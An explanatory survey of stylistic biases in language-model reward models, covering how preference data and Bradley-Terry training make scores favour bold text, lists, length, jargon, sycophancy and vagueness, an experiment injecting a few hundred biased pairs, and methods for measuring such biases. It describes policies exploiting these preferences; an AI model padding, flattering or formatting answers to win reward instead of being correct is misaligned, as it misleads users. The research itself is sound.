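# Formatting, tone and stylistic preferences in language-model reward models

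## What reward models are and when a preference for style is an error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. People cannot grade every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have used these scores to train their models towards higher-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many reward models give a higher score to an answer with a bulleted list, bold text, an emoji or a confident tone, even when these make the answer no more correct or useful, and a language model trained on the scores can learn to write this way. A reward model has a stylistic bias when an answer's form or tone changes its score without a change in quality that justifies it.

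### From a prompt to a trained assistant

The process starts with a prompt, such as "How do I descale a kettle?", and two answers to it, usually from language models. A paid annotator, a member of the public or another language model then marks the better answer. These labelled pairs make up the preference data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined preference data that included about 50,000 comparisons with votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website and about 61,000 labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4.

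To build a reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small output layer that produces a single number. They then need a rule that connects the numbers to the labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, state in this form:

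P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the labellers' actual choices. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This expression has no term for correctness, so anything that helps to tell chosen answers from rejected ones lowers it, whether that is a true statement or a list of bullet points.

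Suppose two answers to the kettle question use the same words, but one has its key steps in bold. The reward model scores the plain answer 2.0 and the bold one 2.5. Since sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62, the model predicts that a labeller would pick the bold answer 62% of the time. If the plain answer were better in substance and earned 0.3 extra points for it, the bold answer would still lead by 0.2, and the model would predict that a labeller would pick the worse answer 55% of the time.

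Liu and colleagues give three answers about Schrödinger's cat and their scores from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model. A correct sentence, which describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Padding the false sentence with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, and doesn't show how often it happens.

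Once the reward model exists, it scores answers written by the language model in training, called the policy, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much it can change to increase its reward.

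Three procedures recur in the research on stylistic bias. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy using scores for the policy's own answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a reinforcement-learning loop, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs can come from human labels or from a reward model's ranking. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, which writes n answers from which the developer keeps the one with the highest score. It can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. Given the two equally good kettle answers, it returns the bold one every time, even though the reward model estimated only a 62% chance that a labeller would prefer it.

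### Kinds of evaluator

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes one answer and returns one number. Some versions return several numbers, such as scores for correctness, readability and verbosity. A pairwise model takes two answers together and returns either a choice between them or a probability that one is better. It doesn't score answers individually, so reinforcement learning with it requires an extra step to convert its comparisons into scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a double-elimination tournament among the answers for this step in its experiments.

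An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to pick the better answer or to grade a single one. It needs no special training on preference data. Developers can also train a language model to judge answers and have it write an assessment before its verdict or grade. Such a model is usually called a generative reward model.

DPO also produces an evaluator. Its score for an answer, called the implicit reward, is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. The full formula includes a scaling constant and a term that depends only on the prompt, but neither changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. If DPO training made bulleted answers more likely, they have a high implicit reward.

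Using a different type of evaluator does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested scalar, pairwise and generative reward models, GPT-4 as a judge and a DPO-trained model, and none was neutral across all the features they tried.

### When style deserves a higher score

A reward model "prefers" bold text only in the sense that it gives the bold version a higher score. That alone does not make the half point in the kettle example a mistake. Someone descaling a kettle with vinegar will find step three faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph, and a labeller who picks the list for that reason has judged well. A numbered list would probably spoil an answer about the causes of a war, where much of the argument lies in how one point leads to the next.

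Tone works in a similar way. A hedge, meaning a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", makes a correct answer slightly less useful and a wrong answer less harmful, because it prompts the reader to check. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use this to define an ideal ranking for questions the reward model can judge. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer should score lowest. A reward model that penalises every hedge therefore misranks the two wrong answers, while one that rewards every hedge misranks the two correct ones. So a stylistic preference only counts as a bias relative to some standard, and the literature uses at least three.

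### Three standards for calling a preference a bias

The simplest standard is neutrality, which means the score should not change when only the form does. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature such as bold text or an emoji, removed the feature, and had each evaluator compare the two copies. They say an unbiased reward model should pick the formatted copy close to 50% of the time. The test is easy to run because it needs neither human votes nor an answer key. But it assumes that the formatting has no value to the reader, which is false for the kettle list. It also assumes that removing a feature leaves the content unchanged, which is plausible for bold text but less so for a numbered list whose numbers showed the order of the steps. A 50% win rate is also a weaker condition than neutrality, since a reward model that favoured bold text in half the pairs and penalised it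 in the other half would pass.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead judge reward models against human choices. A reward model should prefer a stylistic feature about as often as people do, and ideally in the same cases. They used a language model to rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority vote with the reward models' choices. If people choose the answer with a list in 75 of 100 pairs, a reward model that chooses it in the same 75 has no bias under this standard.

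That assumes the voters' taste deserves copying, which Zhang and colleagues give reasons to doubt. In the preference data they studied, both people and GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, so the human rate may already contain the error. The labellers are also a small group representing a much larger population of users. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a preference intrinsic to human taste can cause trouble in training, because a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content.

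A third standard lets style count, but never enough for a wrong answer to beat a right one. Liu and colleagues built the RM-Bench benchmark around this idea. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text). The hardest comparisons pair a plainer right answer with a more elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, reports accuracy on these pairs separately.

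Fein and colleagues apply much the same standard to length. They aim for a reward model that doesn't prefer an incorrect answer merely because it is verbose, "not global length neutrality". Their results on school mathematics problems show errors in both directions. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length enough that a shorter wrong answer could beat a long correct one. This standard is limited because it requires a known right answer. Tests can show whether code works and an answer key can show whether a sum is right, but no comparable check exists for a letter of condolence, so a reward model could favour any amount of decoration there without violating the standard.

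These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same reward model. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for bold text whatever the answer, and labellers who see plain and bold copies side by side pick the bold one 62% of the time. By the standard of neutrality, the model is biased. By the standard of human choices, it looks perfect, since its predicted probability is also 62%. (This depends on the metric. The bold copy scores higher in every pair, so if we count only which copy wins, the model prefers bold 100% of the time, against the labellers' 62%.) Whether bold text ever makes a wrong answer outscore a right one depends instead on the usual gap between their scores. The 0.5 points change no result if right answers lead by two points, but if they lead by 0.01, as in the case of Schrödinger's cat, they change the result whenever only the wrong answer is in bold.

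Real measurements also differ depending on the baseline. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that evaluators chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, which is a large bias if the right figure is 50%. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features studied, so people must also have chosen the list most of the time.

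The right standard depends on what the score is for. A score meant to predict votes should match people's preferences, including their preference for lists. For training a policy, correctness seems to be the minimum standard, because a reward model that fails it rewards the policy for wrong answers. The neutrality standard is most useful for detecting whether a feature affects the score, but it doesn't establish whether it should.

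### Reward models and model graders in 2026

Several developers have moved away from scalar reward models for open-ended answers but still use models as graders. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models when it trained its V4 series. It uses fixed rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and grades answers using rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. Shan and Shao describe the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

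*GLM-5* (2026) describes another Chinese model, whose developers combine rules, generative reward models and what they call outcome reward models. They consider the outcome models efficient and low in noise but easier for a policy to exploit through "superficial patterns", and the generative models more robust but noisier. They also use answers written by human experts as examples of style, because they observed that optimization on model-written text alone drifts towards verbose and formulaic prose.

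Pairwise comparison remains common. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a reasoning model as its grader to estimate how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer. It trains the grader on preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar models, so the Bradley-Terry arithmetic still applies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model to compare pairs of answers and adds a separate adjustment in favour of shorter ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar method, and its training data still include human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

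OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of their training practices. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT that also turned out to favour answers mentioning goblins. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4 used standard chat-based RLHF data; it has since added documents about Claude's principles and a more varied set of training environments. Anthropic still uses preference data, which its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists among the text used during reinforcement learning. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company also uses its written constitution for Claude to rank responses. Fein and colleagues note that developers use reward models outside RLHF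 to filter training data, choose among sampled answers and search automatically for prompts that make a model misbehave.

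## How stylistic preferences get from training data into a reward model

The labels in preference data show which answer won but not why. Training reinforces a reward model's use of any feature that helps predict those labels, so its stylistic preferences start with differences in style between the preferred and rejected answers.

### Style in preferred and rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues counted seven features in four collections of preference data. The Arena collection contains users' votes from Chatbot Arena. For AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own, they gathered GPT-4's judgments of 258 models. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback. It graded each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average grade was marked as preferred. RLHFlow pools older datasets, whose labels come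 from both people and models. In each cell below, the first number is for preferred answers and the second is for rejected ones.

| Feature | Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | RLHFlow (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 191.6 / 159.8 | 325.4 / 239.4 | 198.3 / 175.5 | 167.3 / 140.0 |
| Answers with bold text (%) | 7.61 / 4.54 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 2.40 / 1.74 |
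| With a list (%) | 38.84 / 31.67 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 14.99 / 10.77 |
| With an emoji (%) | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| With an exclamation mark (%) | 18.52 / 15.77 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 15.41 / 15.93 |
| With a link (%) | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
| With an affirmative phrase such as "Sure" (%) | 7.30 / 6.45 | 10.08 / 9.11 | 10.94 / 11.73 | 5.58 / 5.19 |

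In all four collections, preferred answers are longer and more often contain bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favours such features more strongly than people do. AlpacaEval fits this conclusion for length and bold text. Its preferred answers are 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% in the human votes from Arena, and 2.5 times as likely to contain bold text, compared with 1.7 times. But the gap for exclamation marks is wider in the human votes, and UltraFeedback has a smaller length gap (13%) than Arena. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading specific qualities first, as UltraFeedback does, leaves less room for format to affect the result. Even so, UltraFeedback's gap for lists (6.6 percentage points) is nearly as large as Arena's (7.2 points).

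They also say that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The counts hardly support a clear contrast, since both features are slightly more common in the answers that Arena users preferred. The claim may come from the first version of the paper, which listed the emoji share in the preferred answers as 0.073%. That is a tenth of the later figure, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

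None of this evidence isolates the labeller's taste. GPT-4 and the Arena users judged different answers to different prompts, and in AlpacaEval especially, a capable model that also writes long, heavily formatted answers could win on content alone. How strongly length predicts the label in the training data also depends on which pairs developers select from the same collection of ratings. In the first version, 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs had a length gap of 47 words, while the 61,135 pairs in the conference version have a gap of 23.

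### What a collection of pairs can teach

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict people's choices without deciding in advance which ones to test. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using, on average, four of 32 learned features. They then used a language model to put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in word count fixed.

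In the Arena data, Markdown formatting was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length, and the feature occurred in 45% of the dataset. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the association, but formatted answers may also be better in some other way, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of their features cause people's choices. They also excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, where votes might depend mostly on correctness.

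Labellers may have preferences that a dataset cannot measure. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, the labels contain no information about whether labellers like bullet points. PRISM and Community Alignment both collected conversations about values, but their answers vary in different ways. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 language models, and they differ a good deal in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values. These differ more in topic, and their style is fairly consistent. A reward model trained on PRISM therefore has more opportunity to learn a preference for a particular tone.

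The tone a reward model would learn depends on the source of its training data. Reddit users gave informal language or slang a 7-point advantage, while PRISM's annotators gave a neutral, formal tone a 9-point advantage. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, but answers that asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lost 8 points in PRISM. Developers often pool such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals. A reward model could learn to distinguish the settings by the prompt, or it could learn an average that suits neither group.

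### Why labellers reward form

Anyone can see at a glance that an answer has headings, but checking its facts may take longer than reading it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo examined how this affects ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using paid workers from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. One group rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

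The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller effects. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. The agreement scores were 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 means perfect agreement. This fits the idea that people rely on what is easy to see, although some of the disagreement could reflect uncertainty about the facts.

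Plain carelessness doesn't explain the results. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt as an attention check, and the workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The workers also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers, even though neither kind of error depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that the workers formed an overall impression first and that it influenced their other judgements. If so, a neat layout or a confident tone could make an answer seem more accurate as well as better presented.

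In a further experiment on tone, the researchers instructed language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the workers' error reports with their own checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. Across the experiment, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this alone doesn't show which influenced the other.

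Time limits probably make the problem worse. To collect human judgements for their own study, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid Prolific workers one dollar per submission at a rate of 15 dollars an hour, which allows four minutes. Workers had to read a question and two answers, choose between them and justify the choice in writing. In that time, a worker can notice that an answer about exercise has a numbered list but can hardly check its medical claims.

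Haste can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 has no incentive to rush and it favors formatting too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous answer first, but when the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, it ranked the bolded version above both originals. They present this as an illustration and don't estimate how often such reversals happen. When GPT-4 labels training pairs, a reversal like this is recorded as an ordinary judgment that the bolded answer is better.

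### From a majority to a fixed bonus

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs from the Skywork collection, which was used to train four of the reward models in their study. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. The researchers call these human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and such collections can mix human labels with model-generated ones, as RLHFlow does. The percentages therefore describe the labels and may not reflect what people prefer.

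The Bradley-Terry model converts this percentage into points. Suppose that a list is the only difference between two answers and that it adds a bonus, b, to the score. If the list wins 65.5% of the time, the average training loss on such pairs is

L(b) = −0.655 log sigmoid(b) − 0.345 log sigmoid(−b)

The slope of this function is sigmoid(b) − 0.655. The loss is therefore lowest when sigmoid(b) = 0.655, which gives

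b = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

The same calculation for jargon gives a bonus of about 0.18. These bonuses predict the label proportions exactly. But as with bold text in the kettle example, the version with the list now scores higher in every otherwise tied pair, so a 65.5% majority becomes a 100% preference. Even the slight majority for jargon becomes a 100% preference in such pairs.

How often the answer with a list wins also depends on how much the two scores differ for other reasons. Suppose a list adds 0.64 points to an answer's score, and everything else makes the scores differ by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero. If the standard deviation of that amount is 2 points, the answer with the list wins about 63% of comparisons. If it is half a point, the answer with the list wins about 90%. The same reward model can therefore favor lists only mildly among ordinary answers,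 but almost always when researchers test it on two versions of the same answer that differ only in the list.

The calculation assumes that labellers chose answers because of the list, which may not be true of real pairs. Suppose that labellers ignore layout and always choose the more accurate answer, which is the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could recognise accuracy would need no list bonus to predict these labels. One that couldn't would learn the same list bonus of 0.64 as before, because the list would be the best predictor available to it. As Movva and colleagues point out, models can learn a feature whether or not it caused the labellers' choices. A stylistic bias can therefore arise even when labellers judge only substance, if the reward model is bad at judging substance and the better answers in its training pairs tend to share a style.

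The feature counts offer a rough check on whether tendencies in the data carry over to the reward model. FsfairX, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested for neutrality, was trained on the RLHFlow data. Its preferences matched the direction of that data on all six features other than length, even where the difference in the data was small. For example, emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, and FsfairX chose the version with the emoji only 15% of the time.

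The preferences of Zephyr, a DPO model trained on the UltraFeedback data, match its training data less closely. The researchers describe its preferences for exclamation marks and links as consistent with that data, but it favoured exclamation marks in 72% of pairs even though they were slightly more common in the rejected answers. It also chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time, although bold text was more common in the preferred answers. Predictions based on overall counts can therefore be wrong, perhaps because the counts ignore other differences between the answers.

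### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues give stronger evidence that labels can create a preference, because they changed the data themselves. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and say they removed the samples containing the formatting under study. (The main text of the conference version instead describes keeping pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0, but the caption to its results still describes the removal.) They then used the method from their neutrality test to pair each formatted answer with a plain copy, and labelled the formatted one as preferred.

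They mixed small numbers of these pairs into the original data and trained reward models from the open language model Llama-3-8B-it for one pass through the data. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs per feature and recorded how often it favoured the formatted copy.

| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Approximate number | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
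| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 percentage points, and the next 900 added only 8 more. For bold text, most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so the first small rise for bold text could be chance, but the rise to 88% could not. The researchers also trained a reward model with both kinds of pair, using 0.70% for bold text and 1.40% for lists because bold text tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. This model favoured bold text in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%.

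Such small additions can work because most of the original data has no bearing on how the model scores lists. If neither answer in a pair contains a list, a list bonus adds nothing to either score, so the pair does not directly affect the bonus's size. If the researchers did remove every list from the original data, the added 0.70% made up all of the direct evidence about lists. The added pairs also all favored lists. In the Skywork example, the 34.5% of cases in which the list lost keep the bonus at 0.64, but when the list wins every time, a larger bonus always lowers the loss, and only the limited amount of training stops the bonus from growing. The reward models trained on batches of 128 pairs, so at the 0.70% level there was about one added pair in each batch.

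The experiment therefore shows how little data can be enough when nothing contradicts it. It doesn't estimate the effect of a few hundred similar pairs in an ordinary dataset, where lists also appear in rejected answers. The researchers also made the test pairs by the same method as the added ones. Removing the list markers may make the plain copy read awkwardly, and a reward model could learn to penalise that awkwardness instead of rewarding lists.

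The untouched baseline favoured bold text 57.5% of the time, even though bold text had reportedly been removed from its training data. That is only about two standard errors above 50%, but the preference could come from the base language model, in which case filtering the preference data wouldn't remove it.

### When people and a reward model lean in opposite directions

Amplification can turn a mild preference into a strong one, but it doesn't explain how a mild dislike becomes a preference, which Bharadwaj and colleagues appear to have found. Each of their rewritten pairs varied one of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For each feature, they measured how the difference in its amount between the two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. A positive correlation means the answer with more of the feature tended to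 be chosen. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward model's.

The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. That compares only the sizes of the two correlations, but their difference in sign matters more. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, a feature that labellers choose less than half the time gets a negative bonus, and training that exaggerates the labels should make that bonus more negative. The model's positive correlation therefore can't come from exaggerating these people's average taste.

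The preference could still be an exaggerated copy of other people's. The participants whose judgements produced the −0.12 correlation judged answers rewritten for the study and didn't label the Skywork data. A separate correlation for the 2,500 training pairs showed that the labels leaned towards both structure and jargon. The participants were less favourable to jargon than those labels, possibly because rewriting isolates a feature and makes it more noticeable, as the researchers suggest. Technical terms may accompany real expertise in ordinary training pairs but appear without it in the rewritten ones. A reward model that has learned to treat jargon as a sign of expertise will still reward it there.

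The averages also hide differences between features. People liked lists more in the rewritten pairs than the training labels would suggest, so the negative average for people must come from the other features. The figures for people are based on 100 pairs per feature, so each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. These figures don't show that people dislike all five features, or that the reward model is wrong whenever it favours one.

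The preference for vagueness is the hardest to trace to the labels. The correlation between vagueness and human preference was about the same in the training pairs as in the rewritten ones, yet the reward models chose vague answers far more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. That is a good explanation for structure and a plausible one for jargon, but a simple majority in the labels doesn't seem to be enough to explain vagueness. The preference may come from the base model, or from something that accompanies vague answers in the data, such as the number of separate points they cover.

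## How stylistic preferences are measured

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in accuracy, length and layout, so if a reward model prefers the longer one, length may not be the reason. Researchers can adjust for the other differences statistically, or they can edit an answer so that, ideally, only one feature changes. Editing gives them more control, but edits often change other features too, and the edited pairs may be unlike anything a reward model scores during training.

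### Adjusting for style in ordinary comparisons

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the developers of Chatbot Arena adjusted their leaderboard for style. The leaderboard already used a Bradley-Terry model, but one that scores each competing language model instead of each answer. The developers added four measures of style to the formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

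Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two language models. Each z measures how A's answer differs from B's in length or in the number of lists, headers or bold passages, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression finds the strengths and weights that best fit the users' votes. If a language model wins mainly because it writes longer answers, the length term should account for those wins and the model's estimated strength should fall.

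To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalises the result so that the weights are comparable across features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
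|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalisation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win 56% of the time, compared with 51% for an answer with one standard deviation more lists.

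Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the weight for lists, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the regression attributes part of the effect of length to them. Anything else correlated with length can cause the same error. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which may be both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of the benefit of good reasoning to a preference for length, and would underrate a model that reasons well.

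The adjustment changed some rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. The result can also depend on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th to 14th with length alone, to 8th with Markdown alone and to 10th with both. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and only moved from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS says it rose substantially.

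In a later LMArena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. They acknowledge that positive answers may also be better, so this version has the same weakness.

These weights describe the people who voted. To study a reward model instead, researchers could replace the votes with the model's choices or compare the average scores of answers with and without a feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, considered but rejected the second option, partly because some features rarely occur in ordinary answers. One feature they studied was triple spacing between words, which they could test only by adding it to answers themselves.

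### Deleting a feature

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems with a neutrality test, which compares an answer with a copy that lacks the feature. For each feature, they made 200 pairs from seven open language models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the original answer, counting each tie as half a win.

With 200 pairs, the win rate of a neutral evaluator will rarely be exactly 50%. If each comparison is like a coin toss, the standard error is

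√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such tests would give a win rate between 43% and 57%. The baseline reward model in the experiment with added biased pairs, which chose bold text 57.5% of the time, is just outside this range. A neutral model would land at least that far from 50%, in one direction or the other, in about 3 or 4 tests out of 100. Its win rate for lists, 51%, is only 0.3 standard errors above 50% and is no evidence of a preference.

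Zhang and colleagues report 42 win rates in their main comparison, one for each combination of seven evaluators and six features. Even if every evaluator were neutral, about two rates would probably fall outside the range by chance. Most of the reported rates are much further from 50%, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but a single rate of 57% or 58% is weak evidence of a preference. Halving the standard error would require four times as many pairs.

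A win rate of 50% is also ambiguous, since an evaluator can get it by calling every pair a tie or by choosing at random. And because the win rate ignores the size of each difference, a reward model that adds 0.01 points for bold text looks as biased as one that adds three. Wang and colleagues therefore use the average difference in score between the two versions, but a few very large differences can outweigh many small ones in the other direction. A reader needs both numbers to tell a weak, consistent preference from a strong, occasional one.

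Deletion also limits researchers to answers that already contain the feature, and an answer written as a list may be well suited to that format. Removing the step numbers from a recipe may damage a sensible layout, while adding numbers to an essay may impose an unsuitable one. A reward model could therefore favour lists in one test and not in the other without being inconsistent.

### Rewriting an answer

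Researchers can't add or remove vagueness or jargon by editing a few symbols, so they ask a language model to rewrite the answer. They aim for a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. But a model asked to add jargon may also correct a typo, smooth an awkward sentence or insert phrases it tends to use. Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models, so an answer's score could rise or fall simply because of which model rewrote it.

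Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting twice to deal with this. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the method as follows. A language model first rewrites an answer to increase the feature. It then rewrites that version to take the increase out again. The researchers discard the original and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = average of [r(first rewrite) − r(second rewrite)]

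Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 2.0. A rewriter adds jargon, which lowers the score by 0.1, but also polishes the answer, which raises it by 0.4. The rewrite scores 2.3, so comparing it with the original would wrongly suggest that jargon raises the score by 0.3. A second rewrite removes the jargon but keeps the polish, and it scores 2.4. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of jargon, −0.1.

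The side effects only cancel if both versions have them to the same degree. If the second pass polishes the text further and adds another 0.1, the estimate becomes −0.2. Rewriting twice also doesn't remove changes that come with the feature itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a short sentence on the benefits of exercise and a longer version of it. The longer version adds a recommendation to do aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. A reward model could score it higher because of its length, its extra information or its additional jargon.

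He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of the problem in *RewardExplainer*. They had a language model rewrite an answer to "Why can cattle fly?" so that it would answer directly before giving context. The original said both that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they aren't naturally capable of flight. The new version began by stating plainly that cattle can't fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. He and colleagues present this as an effect of directness, but the new sentence also supplied a clear and correct answer. When they made the opposite change to an answer that was correct throughout, the score fell by only 1.31.

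Automated checks can miss this kind of change. Two language models graded a sample of 50 response pairs from He and colleagues on whether the rewrites made the intended edit and left the rest alone. The average marks were above 9 out of 10, but one of the graders had written the rewrites. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies, reasoning that a preference that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits. To save money, they compared each rewrite with the original instead of rewriting twice, so any improvement that all three rewriters make would still count as an effect of the feature. They also assumed that the originals lacked the feature, which was true for most of their tests, but for one feature a third of the originals already had it.

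Bharadwaj and colleagues turned their pairs into two measures. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let mᵢ be 1 if Δᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges chose the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. With N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

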